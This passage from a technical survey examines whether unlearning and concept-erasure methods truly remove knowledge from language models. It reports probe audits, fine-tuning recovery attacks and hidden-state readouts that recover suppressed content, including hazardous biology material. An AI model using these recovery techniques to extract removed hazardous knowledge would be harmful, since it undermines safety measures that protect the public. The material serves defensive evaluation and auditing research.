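*AGT^AO* (2026) uses this scheme for unlearning. It treats the worst perturbation it finds as a proxy for the way the knowledge is most likely to return. Unlearning already destabilizes a model, so the adversarial part starts only after a warm-up phase.

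The size of δ must be limited because a large enough perturbation could encode the answer itself, just as a large pretrained decoder might already contain the date of the Lisbon earthquake. We could then learn nothing about the model from the adversary's success.

In latent adversarial training, the perturbed hidden states pass through the model's later layers, and only the output affects the loss. The training therefore tests whether a small perturbation would make the model give the answer, while a probe tests whether the answer can be decoded from the hidden state. In the two-coordinate example, the decoder ignores the coordinate that carries the century. Perturbing that coordinate would not change the output, so the training would leave it unchanged, and a probe could read the century as easily as before.

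Yan and colleagues compared RMU with and without latent adversarial training on the Harry Potter books. Adding latent adversarial training preserved much more of the model's other knowledge, with a retain-set score of 46.4 against 14.9 for RMU alone, but didn't make the forgetting more durable. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 examples from the forget set, verbatim recall was 93.9 with latent adversarial training, 91.9 without it, and less than 0.1 for PRISM. After 100 steps, PRISM's verbatim recall had risen to 13.3. Its knowledge recall had risen from zero at 50 steps to 37.5, compared with 47.5 for RMU with latent adversarial training.

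## Constraining only the direction a probe reads

Minimax training can change anything in the model that helps defeat the probe. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (PGA) introduced a method that needs less computation, because a linear probe reads only one direction of the hidden state. At each layer, the trainer finds that direction and adjusts the model until the text it should forget and ordinary text look the same along it.

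PGA's probe predicts whether the model has memorized a passage well enough to recite it. This label has only two values, like REPO's toxic and harmless, and hiding it would not hide a fact such as the year 1755. PGA's experiments matter here mainly because they test whether the model uses the direction a probe reads.

### Testing a probe on a text it has never seen

A linear probe can separate any two different vectors, so separating one memorized passage from one ordinary passage proves nothing. Some of the paper's toy experiments have this problem. The model held a single secret, and the probe scored 1.000 after every unlearning method the researchers tried.

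For larger models, they used a leave-one-out test:

1. Pick passages to which the model assigns a high probability, such as the MIT and Apache software licences. For each one, write a paraphrase in the same register that the model finds improbable, and a second paraphrase that strays further. (One of the paraphrases of the MIT licence begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently".)
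2. Place every text after each of 24 neutral openings and save the hidden state at the last token, at every depth of the residual stream.
3. Set aside one memorized passage and its paraphrase. Train a logistic regression to separate the other memorized passages from their paraphrases, then have it classify the pair it has not seen.
4. Repeat until every passage has had its turn.

They compared the probe's accuracy with two baselines. For the first, they ran the same procedure on the two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model memorized, to measure how well a probe can separate texts merely because of rewording. For the second, they trained a probe on shuffled labels. The reported gap is the probe's accuracy minus the paraphrase baseline. At the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small, six-layer open model, the probe scored 0.992, the paraphrase baseline 0.455 and the shuffled baseline 0.549,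 so the gap was 0.537.

| Model | Parameters | Passages | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537 (layer 6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449 (layer 21) |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471 (layer 11) |

Not all of this gap comes from memorization. A randomly initialized copy of Pythia-70M, which has memorized nothing, had a mean gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven passages, so the architecture alone produces nearly three fifths of the average. The untrained copy's gap peaks at the first layer and disappears by the sixth (−0.042), while the trained model's gap reaches 0.643 at layer 4 and is still 0.241 at layer 6, so only the readings from the deeper layers are good evidence of memorization.

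Vocabulary explains some of the rest. When the researchers matched memorized and control continuations on the words they contain, the probe's accuracy on new examples was only 0.59 to 0.73. But the probe does not simply detect legal prose, since on GPT-2 Medium it labelled only 14.9% of 19 unmemorized legal passages as memorized.

### Removing the direction leaves recall in place

The researchers then erased the direction the probe had found. They fitted the probe at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, where the seven-passage gap was largest, and projected its weight vector ŵ out of the residual stream, which amounts to one round of INLP. The gap at layer 4 fell from 0.643 to 0.161, so the probe there could hardly distinguish the memorized passages from paraphrases, though part of the gap returned in later layers. The model could still recite the passages. Its average log-probability per token changed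 by at most 0.116 nats on any of them, so each token became, on average, at most about 11% less likely.

For unlearning, this means that an eraser can pass a probe audit at the layer where it is installed and leave the behaviour intact. Training can also suppress the behaviour while a probe can still read the information from the hidden states. The researchers trained a toy model that had memorized nine passages to imitate the outputs of a second network that had never stored them. The probability of reciting the passages fell by more than four orders of magnitude, but the probe at the third layer still scored 0.922, compared with 0.589 on the second network.

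The separation may work like the previous section's example of a coordinate that the decoder ignores. One coordinate could mark that the model is reciting without affecting the output, while a second carries the next word of the passage. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *GSS*, reached the same idea independently and built a method on it. GSS (gated subspace steering) uses one direction, u, to detect memorization and another, v, to correct it. It chooses them together by maximizing

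uᵀMv, where M = E[h gᵀ] over memorized tokens

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the hidden state h. The product is large when h has a large component along u and moving h along v changes the loss a lot. A constraint limits the variance of u·h on ordinary text. Solving for u and v means whitening M with the covariance of ordinary hidden states and taking the leading pair of singular vectors. In the recitation example, u is the coordinate that marks reciting and v is the one that carries the next word.

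At run time, GSS changes a hidden state only if its reading along u exceeds a threshold that about 5% of ordinary readings pass. GSS reduced the share of test sequences that the model completed word for word from 89.3% to 7.0% on Pythia-6.9B and from 52.9% to 6.9% on Pythia-2.8B. However, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on held-out text, rose by half on Pythia-6.9B, from 19.5 to 29.2. These results show that it can be useful for the detector and the corrector to differ, but they measure only what the model outputs.

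An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, used 100 memorized texts (speeches, Bible passages, nursery rhymes) and 100 unmemorized texts of similar style to find a neuron that marks memorization in Pythia 1B. Slonski then used that neuron to label two million tokens in a large corpus and trained probes on the labeled tokens. Subtracting the probe direction suppressed recitation. Given Martin Luther King's line about his children living one day "in a", the edited model no longer predicted "nation". Its top predictions were "house" (22%) and "place" (11%), and its loss on unmemorized text hardly changed. Slonski concluded that the probe had found a feature with a causal role.

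The two findings are compatible because the edits differ. Slonski subtracted α(h·ŵ)²ŵ, which can push a hidden state's reading past zero. With α = 1, a reading of 3 becomes −6. The edit also acted at many layers, and a search algorithm tuned its strength at each one to raise the loss on memorized text. This is closer to steering than to erasure, and because the search optimized for suppressing recitation, its success is weak evidence that the direction carries recall. The Pythia-70M direction was fitted to seven passages in a model with 512 coordinates, so it is poorly determined, since many directions separate so few examples. The Pythia-70M result shows that recall doesn't depend on this one direction at this one layer, but the model may still use whatever the probe detects.

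### One squared number per layer

PGA trains the model instead of projecting at run time, and it constrains several layers at once. Its objective is

L(θ) = λ_c · L_clean(θ) + λ · Σ over d, i of ( ŵ_d · [h_d(mᵢ) − h_d(cᵢ)] )²

Here mᵢ is the i-th memorized passage, cᵢ is its paraphrase, and h_d is the hidden state at depth d at the final token. The sum also runs over the neutral openings. The bracket is the difference between the two hidden states, and its product with ŵ_d is a single number that measures this difference along the direction the probe reads. L_clean is the ordinary next-token loss on the unmemorized text, which protects the model's general ability.

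The researchers refitted the probe every 25 steps on Pythia-70M to keep its direction up to date. Each step was one pass over the passages, so the 200-step run allowed only about eight refits. Gradient reversal keeps pushing a probe's loss upwards, whereas this penalty cannot go below zero, so it does not push the two groups past each other.

Penalizing the whole difference instead, ‖h_d(mᵢ) − h_d(cᵢ)‖², also penalizes the model for representing that two texts use different words, which it needs to do. On Pythia-70M, PGA suppressed 59.4 nats of recall for each nat of extra loss on ordinary text, compared with 8.96 for the whole-vector penalty, or 3.05 when the whole-vector penalty had the same weight as PGA.

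PGA is probably the more efficient method, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its damage to ordinary text was only 0.055 nats, so small changes in how one measures it have a large effect on the ratio. With a different set of ordinary text, the damage was 0.121 nats and the ratio fell to 26.9. The damage from the whole-vector penalty also changed erratically as the penalty grew, falling from 6.1 nats at the weakest setting to 0.5 and then rising to 1.8.

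The researchers also compared PGA with four standard unlearning methods on Pythia-70M. The third column shows how much of the model's ability remains, measured as its original perplexity divided by its perplexity after training. The last column converts this ratio into extra loss.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Ability kept | Extra loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA (gradient ascent) | Assign a low probability to the memorized text | 2% | 3.9 |
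| NPO | The same, relative to the original model | 39% | 0.94 |
| RMU | Send hidden states towards a random vector | 67% | 0.40 |
| IDK | Answer "I don't know" | 79% | 0.24 |
| PGA | Match hidden states along the probe's direction | 89% | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent suppressed recall by 63.4 nats, against 3.25 for PGA, but it severely damaged the model. It achieved about 16 nats of suppression per nat lost, which is lower than PGA's 26.9 but not drastically so. After RMU and IDK, the probe still scored at least 0.86 in the deep layers.

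If recall does not depend on the probe's direction, PGA most likely reduces it because the training changes weights throughout the network. The easiest way to make a memorized passage resemble its paraphrase may be to process it as a paraphrase, and nothing in the objective rewards the model for retaining the ability to recite the passage.

On Mistral-7B, the researchers constrained five layers between 16 and 32. Recall fell by 2.63 nats, at a rate of 3.6 nats for each nat of extra loss. This implies about 0.73 nats of extra loss, enough to double the model's perplexity. PGA therefore did not reduce recall as efficiently on the largest model as on the smallest.

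### A probe that is always wrong

After PGA, the probe in the Pythia-70M comparison scored 0.000. The May 2026 version of the paper presented such scores as erasure "below chance", a stronger result than randomness, but the latest version does not.

If training moved the memorized passages to the probe's negative side and the paraphrases to its positive side, the probe would get all 14 texts wrong and score 0.000. The label would still be as readable as before, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct.

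The remedy is orientation-corrected accuracy, which counts a reliably wrong probe as a good one:

acc± = max(acc, 1 − acc)

This changes the conclusion about PGA's erasure in three of the four models the researchers examined. On GPT-2 Medium, they used a variant that involves no training and projects out two directions computed from the differences between the groups' means and variances.

| Model | Raw accuracy after the edit | Corrected accuracy |
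|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M (layer 6, four runs) | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium (layer 21) | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B (layers 24 and 28) | 0.417 | 0.583 |

Mistral-7B looks better only at those two layers. At the layer the probe reads best, its corrected accuracy after PGA was still 0.881.

Corrected accuracy needs its own baseline because random guessing scores above 0.5 on average. On seven texts, a guessing probe gets at least four right or at least four wrong, so its corrected accuracy is at least 0.571 and averages 0.656. With 30 texts, the average drops to 0.572. Taking the highest score over all layers, as an auditor would, raises the baseline further. When the researchers shuffled the labels on Pythia-70M, the 95th percentile of this highest score was 0.929, equivalent to 13 correct answers out of 14.

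The untouched model also scored 0.929 in the comparison with GA, NPO, RMU and IDK. An auditor using this statistic could not confidently tell that the model had memorized anything, so the probe readings in that comparison are little help in ranking the methods. The test on 30 documents from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, has more power. In that test, the gap peaked at 0.413, and the accuracy at that layer was 10.5 standard deviations above its shuffled baseline.

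The reversal may also come from the leave-one-out test itself, which can produce reversed readings once the group averages match. That would be less worrying than a flipped signal. PGA's penalty is squared, so training gains nothing by turning a positive difference into a negative one, and on GPT-2 Medium there was no training at all. For example, three pairs might have differences of +1, +1 and −2 along some direction, which sum to zero. If the last pair is held out, the probe learns from the other two that memorized text lies on the positive side, which is wrong for the held-out pair. If either of the others is held out, the remaining two average −0.5, so the probe learns the opposite rule and is wrong again. It scores 0.000 even though the three passages share no signature.

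If this is what happened, reversing the probe's answers would recover the labels within the audit but would not help an attacker with a new passage, so the corrected score would overstate what someone could recover. The researchers' data do not show which explanation is right. Fitting the probe on one set of passages and testing it on a separate set, instead of rotating through a single small set, would remove the artefact.

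### Attackers that read other positions

PGA constrains the hidden state only at the final token, so the researchers trained fresh probes from eight families, linear and nonlinear, on hidden states averaged over all the tokens of a passage. PGA failed against these probes, with corrected readings as high as 0.979, because training had made memorized and paraphrased text look alike only at the final token.

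They fixed this by applying the same penalty to the averaged hidden states. A fresh linear probe then scored 0.548, 0.568 and 0.548 at layers 3 to 5, which is chance level. Recall suppression also improved, from 3.25 to 4.84 nats. The best nonlinear probe still scored 0.789, 0.732 and 0.702 at those layers, and at the last layer the probe score returned to 0.929. The penalty and the linear attacker now read the same averages, so the low linear scores confirm that the choice of position was the problem. They give little evidence about an attacker who reads the hidden states another way, for example by weighting tokens unequally.

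A related variant removes directions at run time, refitting the probe after each removal as INLP does. After four removals at layers 4 to 6 of Pythia-70M, the targeted probe's score had fallen to 0.48, and the model's accuracy on five common benchmarks had changed by at most 2.9 points. This is a weak test of whether the edit harms the model, because Pythia-70M had little ability to begin with. Before the edit, it scored 26.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and 51.6% and 51.9% on two tests where guessing gives about 50%.

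### Licences and other unusual texts

The passages come from a narrow range. Four of the eight used for Pythia-70M are software licences, and the others include a Creative Commons notice, two standard lines of Python and the "lorem ipsum" filler text. The larger set comes from the Pile, so the model did see those documents in training, but 28 of the 30 are from GitHub.

Such texts are unusual even among memorized ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the sequences memorized by models of every size were mostly code snippets and heavily duplicated texts such as open-source licences. The largest model it examined, with 6 billion parameters, also memorized passages that the smaller ones did not. A signature common to licences across three architectures may therefore reflect how models handle text they have seen thousands of times, and the signature may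 be different for text that only large models memorize.

The probe trained on the licences and similar passages doesn't carry over to secrets that a developer adds later. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new string until the model could recite it, then applied the probe, which scored 0.500 at every depth but one, where it scored 0.521. When they inserted five secrets at once, the probes found no signature common to all five. Benchmarks like TOFU insert their facts by fine-tuning, so a PGA result on licences doesn't show how well the method would work on those benchmarks.

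A model can use hazardous knowledge to answer a virology question without reciting any passage, and Slonski expects memorized knowledge to be harder to detect than word-for-word recitation. To apply PGA to WMDP, a developer would need a probe direction that marks the knowledge itself, and would face the same problem of choosing a label as with a linear eraser.

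## Auditing with stronger probes

A linear eraser can fully meet its guarantee and still leave the label as readable as before. For example, at the corners of the earlier quadrant example, a hidden state has two coordinates and takes the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. The label Z is 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ.

Both groups average (0, 0), so linear guardedness already holds and the hidden state has no covariance with the label. This makes the matrix Q in LEACE's formula zero, and the formula reduces to r(x) = x. LEACE leaves all four points where they are. So does the oracle version in *LEACE*, even though it uses the label, because the correction it subtracts is a multiple of the same covariance. Yet x₁x₂ is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so for every point

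Z = (1 + x₁x₂)/2

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, studied predictors like this one, whose scores are polynomials in the coordinates. They proved that no such predictor of degree N beats a constant guess, for any convex loss, if every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in every class. For log loss, the converse also holds. The proof uses the same argument as LEACE, that the average score over a class depends only on the averages of these products. For N = 1, the condition is equal class means. For N = 2, the classes also need equal covariances, and the four points violate this because x₁ and x₂ have covariance 1 in one group and −1 in the other.

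Erasing information from predictors of one degree can leave it readable by predictors of the next. If the sign of x₁x₂x₃ labels the eight points (±1, ±1, ±1), the two groups have equal means and equal covariances, but a cubic predictor reads the label perfectly. Auditors can't simply keep raising the degree, because the number of weights grows too quickly. On a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a quadratic probe needs a weight for each of about 8.4 million products of two coordinates. Most audits of unlearned language models have used linear probes, and the more recent ones add probes that reuse part of the model itself.

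### Linear probes on unlearned models

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined a version of Llama-2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. By Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, the model's familiarity with the books had dropped by 77%. Lynch and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, an ordinary linear probe and one that needed no labels, on trivia questions with two possible answers. On easy questions, the probes found the right answer as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. But the unlearned model also answered trivia questions about as well as the original, so better questions would have exposed the failure without probes.

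RMU was a harder case. Li and colleagues gave it the same four-way linear probe test as CUT, and accuracy was again only slightly above 25% at every layer. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeated the probing on the biology questions and also found nothing meaningful after RMU. In the same experiments, another unlearning method, ELM (erasure of language memory), failed when unrelated filler text came before the question, and the probes then read the answers with high accuracy. Linear probes of this kind can therefore find the answer when the model computes it, so they did not fail on RMU simply because they were too weak to find anything.

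It is still a narrow test. A four-way probe on 4,096 coordinates has 16,384 weights but trains on only about 640 questions, half of the biology set. With fewer examples than coordinates, a linear probe can usually fit any training labels, so it may learn a rule that fails on new questions even if a better one exists. The probe also predicts only the letter of the answer, so the answer's content may still be readable even if the letter is not.

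Linear probes gave the opposite result on models that write code. Developers may want such models to unlearn library functions that have since been deprecated. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) introduced CodeUnlearn-Bench, a suite of six tests ranging from direct prompting to probes at each layer. It ran them on compressed code models of about 7 billion parameters after four unlearning recipes, including ordinary fine-tuning and gradient ascent with a retain term. At every checkpoint, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current usage as well as they did in the original model. A short recovery fine-tune also made the models write deprecated code again, in two model families and for two libraries.

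The recovery result is stronger evidence than the probe result. Deprecated and current calls use different words, so their hidden states will differ whether or not the model still knows how the old function works. A probe may therefore separate them by the wording of the prompt alone.

### Probes that write out the answer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* used a probe that comes closer to what an attacker with the model's weights could build. The procedure was as follows:

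1. Copy the unlearned model's decoder (the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores) and attach the copy to the hidden states at a chosen layer.
2. Freeze the rest of the model and train the copy on 80% of the forget set to predict each token of the correct answer. The tokens of the question don't count towards the loss.
3. Let the probe answer the remaining 20% in free text and score what it writes.
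4. Repeat this for every layer.

The training ran for at most 50 passes over the data and stopped early if three passes in a row brought no improvement.

This probe has several advantages over a four-way classifier. It can express any answer, and it learns from every answer token, whereas a multiple-choice question provides only one letter to learn from. It also reads hidden states that the model computes from the question and the answer so far, so the layers below the probe do part of the computation.

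The probe is still a linear readout, though, so it could not decode the sign-agreement label using one token for each answer. If the token "yes" scored higher than "no" at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it would also score higher at their midpoint, (0, 0). But "no" would have to score higher at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have the same midpoint, so it would also have to score higher there, a contradiction. The probe would miss information stored this way, so even this audit can underestimate what the hidden states contain.

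| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Forget data | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News | Llama-2 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | 100 news articles and 100 questions | Overlap with the true text |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Questions rewritten without answer options | Grade from a language model |

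GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

For almost every method tested on TOFU, probes recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the models' answers. On MUSE-News, the models unlearned with NPO, SURE and SAM reproduced almost none of the articles, with verbatim recall of 0.3 or less, but probes recovered a substantial amount of text from several layers. On questions about the news, probes did better than the models' answers only in the final layers.

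On WMDP, free-text probes reversed the ranking of the methods from the original multiple-choice questions. RMU had brought multiple-choice accuracy down to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked substantially more than either under free-text probes. Models trained with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO gave answers graded near zero, yet the probes still extracted substantial hazardous content from their hidden states.

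A model can therefore pass the four-way linear audit at every layer and still fail this one. But the test sets were small. A fifth of the MUSE-News data is 20 articles and 20 questions, so each question accounts for five percentage points.

### How much two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested whether a probe can detect whether a text belongs to the forget set. They unlearned TOFU and MUSE data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained linear probes on the residual stream at each layer. After every major unlearning method they tried, the probes could still identify forget-set texts that were not in the probes' training data.

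They then measured how much of this signal was left over from the original model. They ran the same texts through the original and the unlearned model and trained a logistic regression on the final hidden states of each. Both regressions predict whether the text is in the forget set, and a penalty pushes them to give the same prediction for the same text. The residual knowledge is

residual = H(label) − average loss of the two agreeing probes

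where H is the entropy of the label, 1 bit if half of the texts are in the forget set. If the best agreeing pair has an average loss of 0.59 bits, the two models share 0.41 bits. Whatever a probe can read only from the original model counts as unlearned knowledge.

For example, on one question about an invented author's most popular book, the probe on the original model gave a probability of 0.95 that the text was in the forget set, and the probe on the unlearned model gave 0.17. On a question about another author's writing style, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, so unlearning had barely weakened that signal.

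The table shows the results for Llama on TOFU, in bits. The last column adds up the two before it.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 0.002 | – |

RMU performed best here, and the five methods ranked in the same order on Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B. The exact values are harder to trust. By definition, the two quantities add up to the information the original model's hidden states carry about the label. The original model is the same in every row, so the sum should be too, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. At least one row must be off by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than the gap between SimNPO and RMU in residual knowledge.

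The figure for the retrained model is also surprisingly low. That model was trained on the retain set but not the forget set, so one might expect its hidden states to differ between the two sets.

Even so, the measure seems to be useful in practice. Across models and methods, the correlation between residual knowledge and the success of two attacks on unlearned models ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

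This audit and the generative probes on RMU measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. A hidden state can indicate that a question is about a forgotten author without containing the author's birthplace. Goel and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that later work test for specific sensitive attributes.

### What a probe may have learned for itself

A strong probe may supply the answers itself. A generative probe, like the ones PARS trains against, is large enough to memorize a few hundred answers, so a high score may reflect the probe's training data more than the model's knowledge.

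Testing on held-out questions prevents the probe from repeating stored answers, but only if those questions are about different facts. TOFU has 20 questions on each author, and a random 80/20 split puts about 16 of each author's questions in the training set. From these a probe can learn, for example, that the author writes crime novels set in a certain city, and reuse this to answer the other four. Splitting by author avoids this, because the probe must then read facts about authors it has not trained on. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* splits its data by question and describes no separate validation set for deciding when to stop training. If it used the evaluation questions for this, its scores are somewhat too high.

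A control task measures how much a probe can learn on its own. The auditor keeps the inputs and the training procedure but replaces the real answers with invented ones, and then compares the two scores:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

In the earlier example, each historical event would get a random year. The model can't know these years, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. For TOFU, the auditor could give each author a random birthplace and use it in every answer that mentions that author's birthplace. If the probe predicts the random birthplaces on "held-out" questions, the split leaks information. The shuffled labels in the *Probe-Geometry Alignment* experiments are a simple version of this control.

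Control tasks don't catch lucky or educated guesses. An author's name may suggest a nationality, and a question about a virus may rule out most answers. The best way to measure this is to run the same probe on a model that never saw the forget set. The fair measure of what survived unlearning is then

share retained = (unlearned − never exposed) / (original − never exposed)

Suppose a probe scores 80% on the original model, 50% on the unlearned one, and 45% on a model that never saw the data. The unlearned model then retains only 5/35, or about 14%, of the knowledge. Without the third score, it would look as if more than half were still there.

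This baseline is easy to build for TOFU, whose authors are fictional, so an auditor only has to fine-tune a fresh model on the retain set. For WMDP, someone would have to pretrain a model on data without the hazardous material. An easier alternative is to compare forgotten facts with facts the original model never knew, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* did.

The audits used different controls. Li and colleagues held out half of their questions and compared probe accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing. That is enough when a probe fails, because a probe that can't beat guessing has clearly not memorized useful answers. Goel and colleagues held out texts and included a retrained model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* held out questions and compared its probes with the original model and with the unlearned models' own answers, but did not report results for a control task or for a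 model that had never seen the data.

The missing baseline matters most for its MUSE-News result, which is scored with ROUGE-L. This metric counts the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Any two news stories share many words such as "the", "of" and "said", so a model that had never read an article would still score well above zero. A verbatim recall of 0.0 probably means unlearning left the model writing broken text on these prompts. Training a probe on 80 other articles could restore ordinary news prose, and so raise the score, without recovering anything about the article being tested.

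The same concern applies to the language model's grades on WMDP, where a fluent answer on the right topic may earn partial credit. The finding that unlearned models keep much of the content in their hidden states is therefore plausible and consistent with Lynch and colleagues' results, but the results from generative probes do not yet establish how much they keep.

### Erasing more than the class means

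A stronger eraser is the natural response if nonlinear probes can still recover information after linear erasure. Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), which gives every class the same mean and covariance while changing the data as little as possible.

A noisy version of the four points shows how it works. Suppose the points whose signs agree have a standard deviation of 3 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 across it, and the other group has the reverse. The cheapest common target is a standard deviation of 2 in both directions. QLEACE therefore multiplies the first group by 2/3 along the diagonal and by 2 across it, and does the opposite to the second group. No quadratic probe can then beat a constant guess. (When the two groups' directions don't line up as neatly as this, an iterative algorithm finds the target covariance.)

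QLEACE has to know each point's label to decide which way to stretch it, so it has the same drawback for unlearning as oracle LEACE. The stretching can also reveal the label. If both groups originally filled the same square, each now fills a shape that is longer along a different diagonal, and a flexible network can learn to tell the shapes apart.

Quirke and Belrose tested this by training image classifiers from scratch on edited data. They measured how hard the data was to learn by training on larger and larger subsets and taking the area under the curve of the validation loss. Higher numbers mean slower learning. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

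| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based edit | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (plain feed-forward network) | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (image transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

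QLEACE slowed the simplest network's learning more than any other method did, but it made the data three times easier for ConvNeXt to learn than the unedited images. This effect is called backfiring. In the first epochs, the modern networks learned more slowly on QLEACE data than on any other. After about 16 epochs, their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on the original images. QLEACE also backfired with some small feed-forward networks on another dataset.

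The two middle columns show attempts to avoid the problem. The gradient-based edit adjusts the images directly until the class means and covariances nearly match. It didn't backfire, but it produces only an edited dataset, not an eraser that can be applied to new examples. ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) applies the same transformation to every example, running LEACE and then projecting out the directions along which the class covariances differ most. This removes only some of the quadratic information. On the original four points, it would remove one diagonal, say (1, 1), and keep (x₁ − x₂)/√2. That value is 0 when the signs agree and ±√2 when they differ, so its size would still reveal the label. In most of the experiments, images were easier to learn after ALF-QLEACE than after LEACE alone.

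They advise caution with all of the quadratic methods and call LEACE reliable. They trained networks on edited images and did not erase anything from a language model, so their results are a warning about the method but don't measure how well it would erase knowledge.

Kernel erasure runs a linear eraser on an enlarged list of features. For the four points, the list could be (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), and the eraser would delete the third entry, the only one that covaries with the label. But anyone who still has x₁ and x₂ can multiply them to recover the label. This is one possible explanation for why a small neural network could still predict gender after every kernel erasure in the opening section's word-vector experiments.

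### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* takes a more direct approach with a method called LEOPARD, which looks for a projection after which the classes have the same distribution. On the four points, keeping x₁ and discarding x₂ achieves this. In both classes, x₁ equals 1 and −1 equally often, so no predictor can recover the label from it, but the projection removes half the dimensions.

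LEOPARD finds such projections by gradient descent on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within class 1 + average similarity within class 2 − 2 · average similarity between the classes

The similarity of two points at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale. For the four points with σ = 2, the two within-class averages are 0.684 each and the between-class average is 0.607, so MMD² is about 0.155. After projecting onto x₁, all three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. With this similarity function, MMD² can be zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, training makes the measured value small on a finite sample, which does not guarantee that the distributions are identical.

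The method was competitive on the biographies from the earlier sections, but it also made professions much harder to predict. Before erasure, a neural network predicted gender from BERT's hidden states with 99.4% accuracy. LEOPARD, with LEACE as its first stage, kept 150 of the 768 dimensions and reduced this to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Accuracy on the 28 professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced accuracy on both gender and professions to 54.1%. LEACE removes a single dimension from these hidden states and lowers profession accuracy by at most about two points, so protecting against nonlinear probes removes much more useful information than protecting against linear ones.

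Two rival methods, FaRM and KRaM, pass the hidden states through a trained neural network instead of a projection. On the biographies, both did worse than LEOPARD at erasing gender and at preserving professions. Probes recovered gender with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM and 56.4% after KRaM, and accuracy on professions was 55.6% and 51.4%. They did better than LEOPARD at erasing race from tweets, reducing a probe's accuracy to 53.7% while losing only two points of accuracy on sentiment, compared with 57.2% and a loss of nearly six points for LEOPARD.

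The same experiments show why an audit needs more than one measure. They included both probe accuracy and description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to learn the label. On the biographies, FaRM did worse on accuracy, because a probe could predict the label more often from its output (58.8% against 55.9%), but better on description length, because the label was harder to learn (237 kilobits against 192).

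Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, alternates between two steps and aims to make hidden states fully independent of the concept. Encouragingly, they found that erasure removes less useful information in more capable language models, because these models represent the concept more separately from everything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* offers a stronger guarantee. It trains an autoencoder and proves that if the trained network has two properties, no predictor can recover the concept. The proof applies to the full population of hidden states, and a network trained on a finite sample can only approximate the two properties. The paper reports a better trade-off between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods, even those trained with the labels of the task they are supposed to protect.

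These erasers have been tested on attributes such as gender and race, but not on knowledge. Facts would pose the same problem as they do for LEACE, but worse. LEOPARD adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of classes, and if each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions had its own answer, there would be 809,628 pairs. The estimate for a class with n examples also divides by n(n − 1), so it is undefined for a class with only one example. A two-valued label such as "hazardous or harmless biology" would avoid these problems, but individual facts could then survive, as they do after linear erasure.

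### An audit checklist

1. Write down the claim before testing it, including the layers, the token positions, the class of probes and the data it covers. Fix the score that will count as a failure.
2. Set aside facts that played no part in fitting the eraser or unlearning the model. Split them by subject, so that no author or event appears in both the training and the test data of a probe.
3. Run every probe on the original model first. If it can't read the facts there, its failure on the unlearned model means nothing.
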